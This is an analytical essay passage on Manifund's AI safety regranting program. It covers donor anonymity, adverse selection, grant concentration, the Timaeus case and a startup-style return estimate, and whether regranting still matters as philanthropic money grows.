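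Another reader pointed out that how much a public application exposes someone depends on their name. An employer who searches for an applicant with a rare name may see the application first, whereas a John Smith's would be buried among thousands of results. The reader suggested making the pages harder to find through a name search while keeping them open to other funders. Chen's reply about openness in general doesn't address this, because funders could still read a proposal if search engines didn't show it to everyone who looked up the applicant. The problem is greatest for small personal grants. The public list for the 2025 cycle includes $500 in emergency travel money and $38,000 in general career support.

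Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. At launch it suggested the LTFF, SFF and Open Philanthropy, and its rules still do. Applicants who follow this advice give up speed, Manifund's main attraction. SFF's main round takes months, so it is little use to someone with an urgent project and a good reason for privacy.

### The unnamed donors

The largest gap in Manifund's openness is that D, the program's original donor, is still anonymous, even though a $500 travel grant has a public page.

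In an online comment, Chen wrote that anonymous giving could become "quite dangerous" as a norm, because people need to be able to trace money to its source. He thought the public should be able to find out who paid for a project that does enormous harm, and that donors should get credit for good projects. He said he remained unhappy about not naming the funders behind Manifund's past AI safety regranting, and admitted that it is always tempting to do what people with money want.

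Chen has also faced the problem as a recipient. In its first round, Lightcone Commons recommended $813,000 for Mox, a San Francisco workspace that he helps run. When someone objected to recipients saying that Lightcone Commons had funded them, Chen asked what recipients should say instead, since journalists and the public would want to know where the money came from.

D supplied about three quarters of the launch budget, so Manifund might have lost the program if it had insisted on naming D. But because D is anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether D had ties to the regrantors or to the projects they funded. Manifund reported that D reviewed the grants in September 2023 and thought them somewhat better than expected, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight to give that opinion.

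## Finding projects that larger funders miss, and funding them early

A regrant achieves little if Coefficient Giving would have paid for the same project a month later. Manifund therefore wants regrantors to look for work that larger funders can't support, don't know about, or would fund too late.

Some projects are too small for a large funder. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, rarely considers grants under $200,000, as Manifund noted when it gave a regranting budget to one of Longview's grantmakers. Other projects are too new to have a track record, or need money for computing or travel before a yearly funding round can provide it. A large funder may also turn down a project it likes in order to protect its reputation, and Manifund adds that large funders are sometimes wrong about a proposal.

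Manifund told its 2025 regrantors that good regrants are often "local, small & fast". A local grant goes to a project that the regrantor knows through their own network and that Coefficient Giving hasn't heard of. "Small" describes the recipient, since an organization that has raised over $1 million probably already has a fundraising team and a public record. A fast grant pays for something that can't wait. Manifund was less excited by Evan Hubinger's grant to the training program MATS than by his grants to the junior researchers he mentored there.

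### ChinaTalk

In 2023 ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, had 26,000 subscribers and a budget of $35,000 a year. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, ran it part-time and lived mainly on consulting work. In *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, he asked for $150,000 to work on ChinaTalk full-time and hire a researcher to cover AI safety in China.

Joel Becker had listened to Schneider's podcast for years, thought it was excellent, and wondered why nobody was funding it. In his public comments he listed harmless explanations, such as funders' nervousness about China, and worrying ones, such as that real experts might think less of Schneider than he did. He then called Schneider and learned that Schneider had only recently started looking for donations, and that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was reportedly enthusiastic but too busy to consider grants of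 this size. The grant now seemed "too good to be true", so Becker asked two people he trusted, including a China expert who had once doubted Schneider's technical knowledge. Both were in favor, and Becker offered $10,000.

Becker and Hubinger eventually gave about $37,000, a quarter of what Schneider had asked for. According to Manifund, this was ChinaTalk's first outside funding. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and lists Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic Ventures and Anthropic among its later funders.

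The grant was small and politically awkward, which fits Manifund's criteria, but it wasn't local. Becker knew Schneider only from listening to his podcast and was responding to a public proposal. Coefficient Giving's later support suggests that the funding gap was temporary and that the regrantors' main contribution was to fund the project first.

### When other funders have a reason

Becker was worried about adverse selection, the danger that a project lacks funding because other funders know something bad about it. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes actual cases. Linch (Linchuan Zhang), then a part-time grantmaker for the LTFF, disguised the details to protect applicants. One academic described a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighboring field told Linch it was common. Some applicants had produced nothing with an earlier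 grant. Linch turned down another applicant after looking into rumors about their integrity. Many of these applicants later got money from someone else.

Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In several cases the LTFF had already rejected the project. The donors had no easy way to find out, because funders seldom publish their reasons for rejecting applicants. Those reasons may rest on private information, and publishing them could hurt the applicant and discourage others from applying.

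Linch also described the opposite mistake. While Linch was still investigating some minor concerns about an applicant, another funder funded the applicant without doing the same checks, and the concerns turned out to be unfounded.

The warning applies mainly to projects that donors hear about through the usual channels. Someone known only to a regrantor has probably not applied anywhere else, so Manifund's preference for local grants also gives some protection against adverse selection. The risk is greater for proposals on its public site.

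Austin Chen replied that the examples had persuaded him to check with other funders a little more often, but he doubted Manifund should spend much effort on the problem. He compared its grants to investments in very young companies, where missing the next Facebook costs more than backing 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad safety grant can also do harm.

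Chen answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth nothing, so funding all of them yields +600. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each, and the rest are worth nothing. Funding all of those yields −1,000, so careful screening is essential. Chen thought the real world was more like the first set, but his only support was intuition and the example of Manifold, which other funders had turned down before Scott Alexander backed it.

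Even in Chen's favorable case, a quick check that caught the four harmful projects and kept the good one would raise the total from 600 to 1,000. His argument therefore counts against slow or crude screening, but not against sending another funder a short message. Chen agreed that checking was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, but thought the delay and interruption outweighed the benefit for smaller ones. By August 2023, Manifund had checked with other funders on only two of roughly 20 grants.

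### Where the money went

Much of the early money went to organizations that were easy to find. The three recipients Becker complained about, MATS, Apollo Research and the LTFF itself, received over 30% of the funding. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, received $335,000 from three regrantors in late 2023, about a sixth of what Manifund granted that year. Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given Apollo $2 million. Manifund concedes that this makes the grant less exciting but still counts it as a success, because Apollo was then only a few months old and has since grown to about forty people.

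In 2025, Richardson judged three regrants to be poor fits. The first was Leopold Aschenbrenner's $200,000 to Epoch AI to pilot a new benchmark, a test for comparing AI models. Epoch had plenty of other funding, though Aschenbrenner noted that none of it was for this project. Richardson wondered whether Epoch's leaders and funders valued the project less than Epoch's other work. He also feared that the benchmark would help companies train more capable models.

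Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a new online publication of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson liked the publication but argued that a donor who wants to support Hendrycks's own work can give to the center directly. Regranting is useful when a donor wants Hendrycks to judge other people's work. Hendrycks objected that it was too early to judge the grant, and suggested looking instead at his earlier $190,000 grant for WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, which had similar features and a longer record. Manifund now lists the WMDP grant among its best, so a regrant can depart from the usual pattern and still turn out well.

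Adam Gleave's $100,000 grant to SaferAI, a French organization working on AI risk management, is the most debatable of the three. Richardson worried that its inexperienced leaders were expanding too quickly, and noted that it already had several funders. Gleave replied that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups with any influence in the EU, and that it could not take Open Philanthropy's money. If Gleave is right, the grant filled the kind of gap Manifund describes, regardless of how well SaferAI is managed.

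Chen noticed that in the three cases, a single, extremely busy regrantor had made a large grant to an organization that already had a lot of money. He compared such grants to adding money to a startup after other investors have recognized its quality, though he said they could still be good uses of money. He also said Manifund was moving to more regrantors with smaller budgets.

In the 2025 cycle, the average regrant was about $14,000, within Manifund's intended range of $5,000 to $50,000, but much of the money went to a few projects. Manifund's dashboard shows that six regrants above $50,000 made up nearly a third of the $2.0 million total, and that eight projects received about $1.1 million of it. Forethought, which researches how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received the most, $365,000 from five regrantors.

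Some of the eight fit Manifund's criteria despite their size. Lyptus Research, which got $150,000 from Becker, is a young group in Sydney, far from the field's main centers. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship at the magazine Asterisk because he thought other funders had overlooked it, and he said he saw no adverse selection. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, is neither small nor obscure, but two of its four regrantors wrote that it has trouble raising money from the usual sources. A third, Marius Hobbhahn, gave it $25,000, about half of what he had left, though he said he had meant to fund individual researchers.

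Most of Manifund's grants are small, but it also gives significant sums to organizations that AI safety funders know well. Some of them may have been unable to get the money elsewhere, but the dashboard doesn't record which other funders turned a project down, so the share of the $2.0 million that filled a real funding gap is unknown.

### Timaeus

Manifund's best evidence for early funding is the research group Timaeus. In August 2023 Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, which uses singular learning theory to study how structure forms in neural networks during training. Four regrantors gave them $143,200. Hubinger, the main funder, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and knew more about him than most donors could. Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave the rest.

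SFF added $455,000 that autumn. In 2024 Timaeus returned to Manifund with *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, which asked for enough to extend its funding from six months to about a year. Gleave gave $50,000 that year because the team had impressed him, though he wrote that he had not studied the research in depth and was generally skeptical of theories of this kind. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked in his organization's offices. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made two grants, of $2 million and $1.5 million.

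In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to automate much of the research on aligning AI. The next month Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

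Manifund (2026) worked out what the first regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with $32 million, which is 20% of Resolution's grant, and divided that by the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has ever had for regranting. Manifund treated all gifts in one year as a single funding round and assumed that Timaeus sold the same share of itself in every round.

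Giving Timaeus 20% of the credit looks cautious if credit is split evenly among founders, since four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus. It looks less cautious if Coefficient Giving funded Resolution mainly because of Geoffrey Irving, who leads it and came from the British institute. Manifund's calculation breaks even when Timaeus gets about 14% of the credit. That threshold and the lower rows of this table are based on Manifund's inputs but are not its own figures.

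| Assumptions | Value of the 2023 regrants |
|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | $7.6 million |
| Counting only the guaranteed part of Resolution's grant | just under $5.2 million |
| Allowing for dilution, at 20% a round | $3.9 million |
| Both changes | $2.6 million |

The second row reflects the terms in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Only $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of three later yearly rounds, the first investors would have kept 0.8³, or 51%, of their original stake. At 10% a round, the regrants would be worth $5.6 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the dilution rate, which nobody can know because Timaeus never sold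 any shares.

The comparison with startups has a deeper problem, because investors value a company for the profits they expect from it, while a grant to a charity is money that the charity will spend. Resolution could spend all $160 million without making AI any safer, and Manifund's return would still be 53-fold. The measure also depends on Coefficient Giving's judgement. A regrantor who backed a valuable project that Coefficient Giving never chose to fund would show no return, even though Manifund exists partly to find such projects.

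Manifund also chose Timaeus as an example after seeing how it turned out. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because Manifund weighed this one success against the cost of all its regrants, and in hits-based giving a few successes are meant to make up for the rest. But one very large grant from one funder is little evidence of whether the next 200 projects will include another Timaeus.

The calculation also assumes that Timaeus would not have existed without the regrants, so it gives them full credit for their share of what followed. Richardson thought it "probable" that the group would have found its later funding anyway, and it had already applied to SFF when the regrants came through. If there was a 10% chance that Timaeus would have failed without Manifund, the regrants would be worth about $760,000 in Manifund's terms, still five times what they cost. But for Timaeus alone to repay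 the whole program, that chance would have to be about 68%, which is hard to reconcile with Richardson's view.

The more likely benefit is time. Hoogland said the money let the group start "months earlier", and Manifund argues that months matter, citing a forecast called AI 2040 in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. A head start in 2023 matters that much only if it lasts. Some of it may well have lasted, since Timaeus had more papers and a longer record when it approached larger funders. But Resolution's founders say they started in 2026 because AI models had only just become good enough to help with theoretical research, so starting Timaeus a few months later might not have delayed Resolution at all.

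### Funder chicken and impact markets

Chen remembers some "funder chicken" among Manifund's regrantors over Timaeus and Apollo. Everyone thought both were obviously good, but nobody was sure whose budget should pay, and each regrantor who held back could save money for something else. Having many independent regrantors can therefore delay a grant when they all know about the same project.

Venture capitalists, by contrast, hurry to invest before others do, because early investors in a good company get more of it for their money. Donors get no such reward, but Manifund would like to create one with an impact market, where early donors could sell shares like its 2023 impact certificates to later funders. With such a market, Manifund's regrantors might have sold their stake in Timaeus when it merged into Resolution, then spent the proceeds on new projects.

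But someone would have to buy that stake. If Coefficient Giving paid the regrantors $7.6 million for their early judgement, it would have that much less for research. The purchase would be worthwhile only if the regrantors used the money better than Resolution or another recipient would have.

A commenter on Manifund (2026) suggested a simpler arrangement, in which a large funder repays the small funder who came first. If a project gets $50,000 from a small funder and then $500,000 from Coefficient Giving, $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small funder. Small funders would then have a reason to support projects they expect Coefficient Giving to like, instead of holding back. SFF's speculators and Lightcone Commons' direct grantors already work similarly. Repayment would help projects that are only too early for a large funder, but not a group like SaferAI, which could not take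 the large funder's money.

### If money stops being scarce

Money was short when Manifund began regranting, but it may soon be plentiful. The technology site TNW reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that a year would provide $37 billion for all causes. If 3% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive more than Coefficient Giving is expected to spend on it in 2026. The value of AI companies could still fall sharply. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that, unlike with FTX, nobody should be able to claw back donations that employees make from honestly earned shares.

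Larger funders are also starting to fund projects quickly and early, as Manifund does. Coefficient Giving confirmed its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, six weeks after their first conversation. In September 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new safety organizations, with initial funding of $200,000 to $2 million, according to Manifund's bulletin. Resolution also has a small regranting budget for other people's alignment research. Manifund's regrantors still have an advantage with grants of perhaps $20,000 to $200,000, which are above BlueDot Impact's usual limit and below Project Tailwind's minimum, but the Transformative AI Fund and SFF's speculators also make grants of that size.

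Adverse selection should get worse as money becomes easier to find. In 2023, a good project could go unfunded because nobody had time to look at it. If a dozen well-funded grantmakers have looked at a public proposal and all passed, a regrantor has more reason to suspect that something is wrong with it. The exception is work that many donors avoid for the same reason. For example, employees of AI companies may be reluctant to pay for campaigns against those companies. Manifund's independence would be valuable in such cases if its own donors and regrantors were willing to fund the work.

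Manifund acknowledges that good opportunities are already scarce and argues that regranting is well suited to creating them. Resolution's founders similarly say that a shortage of experienced researchers to help found organizations limits how much money the field can use, and they admit that their own hiring may make the shortage worse. When founders are scarce, another $100,000 does little unless it persuades someone to start a project they otherwise would not have started.

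Becker's first year shows that this doesn't have to cost much. By his account, three of his eight recipients, including Robert Long, asked for funding only because of him, and their grants totaled $10,450. Finding such people takes conversations and attention, which a bigger budget doesn't automatically provide. Manifund has said it wants to search more actively, perhaps by paying scouts or building a database of everyone in AI safety and using AI models to work out who should apply.
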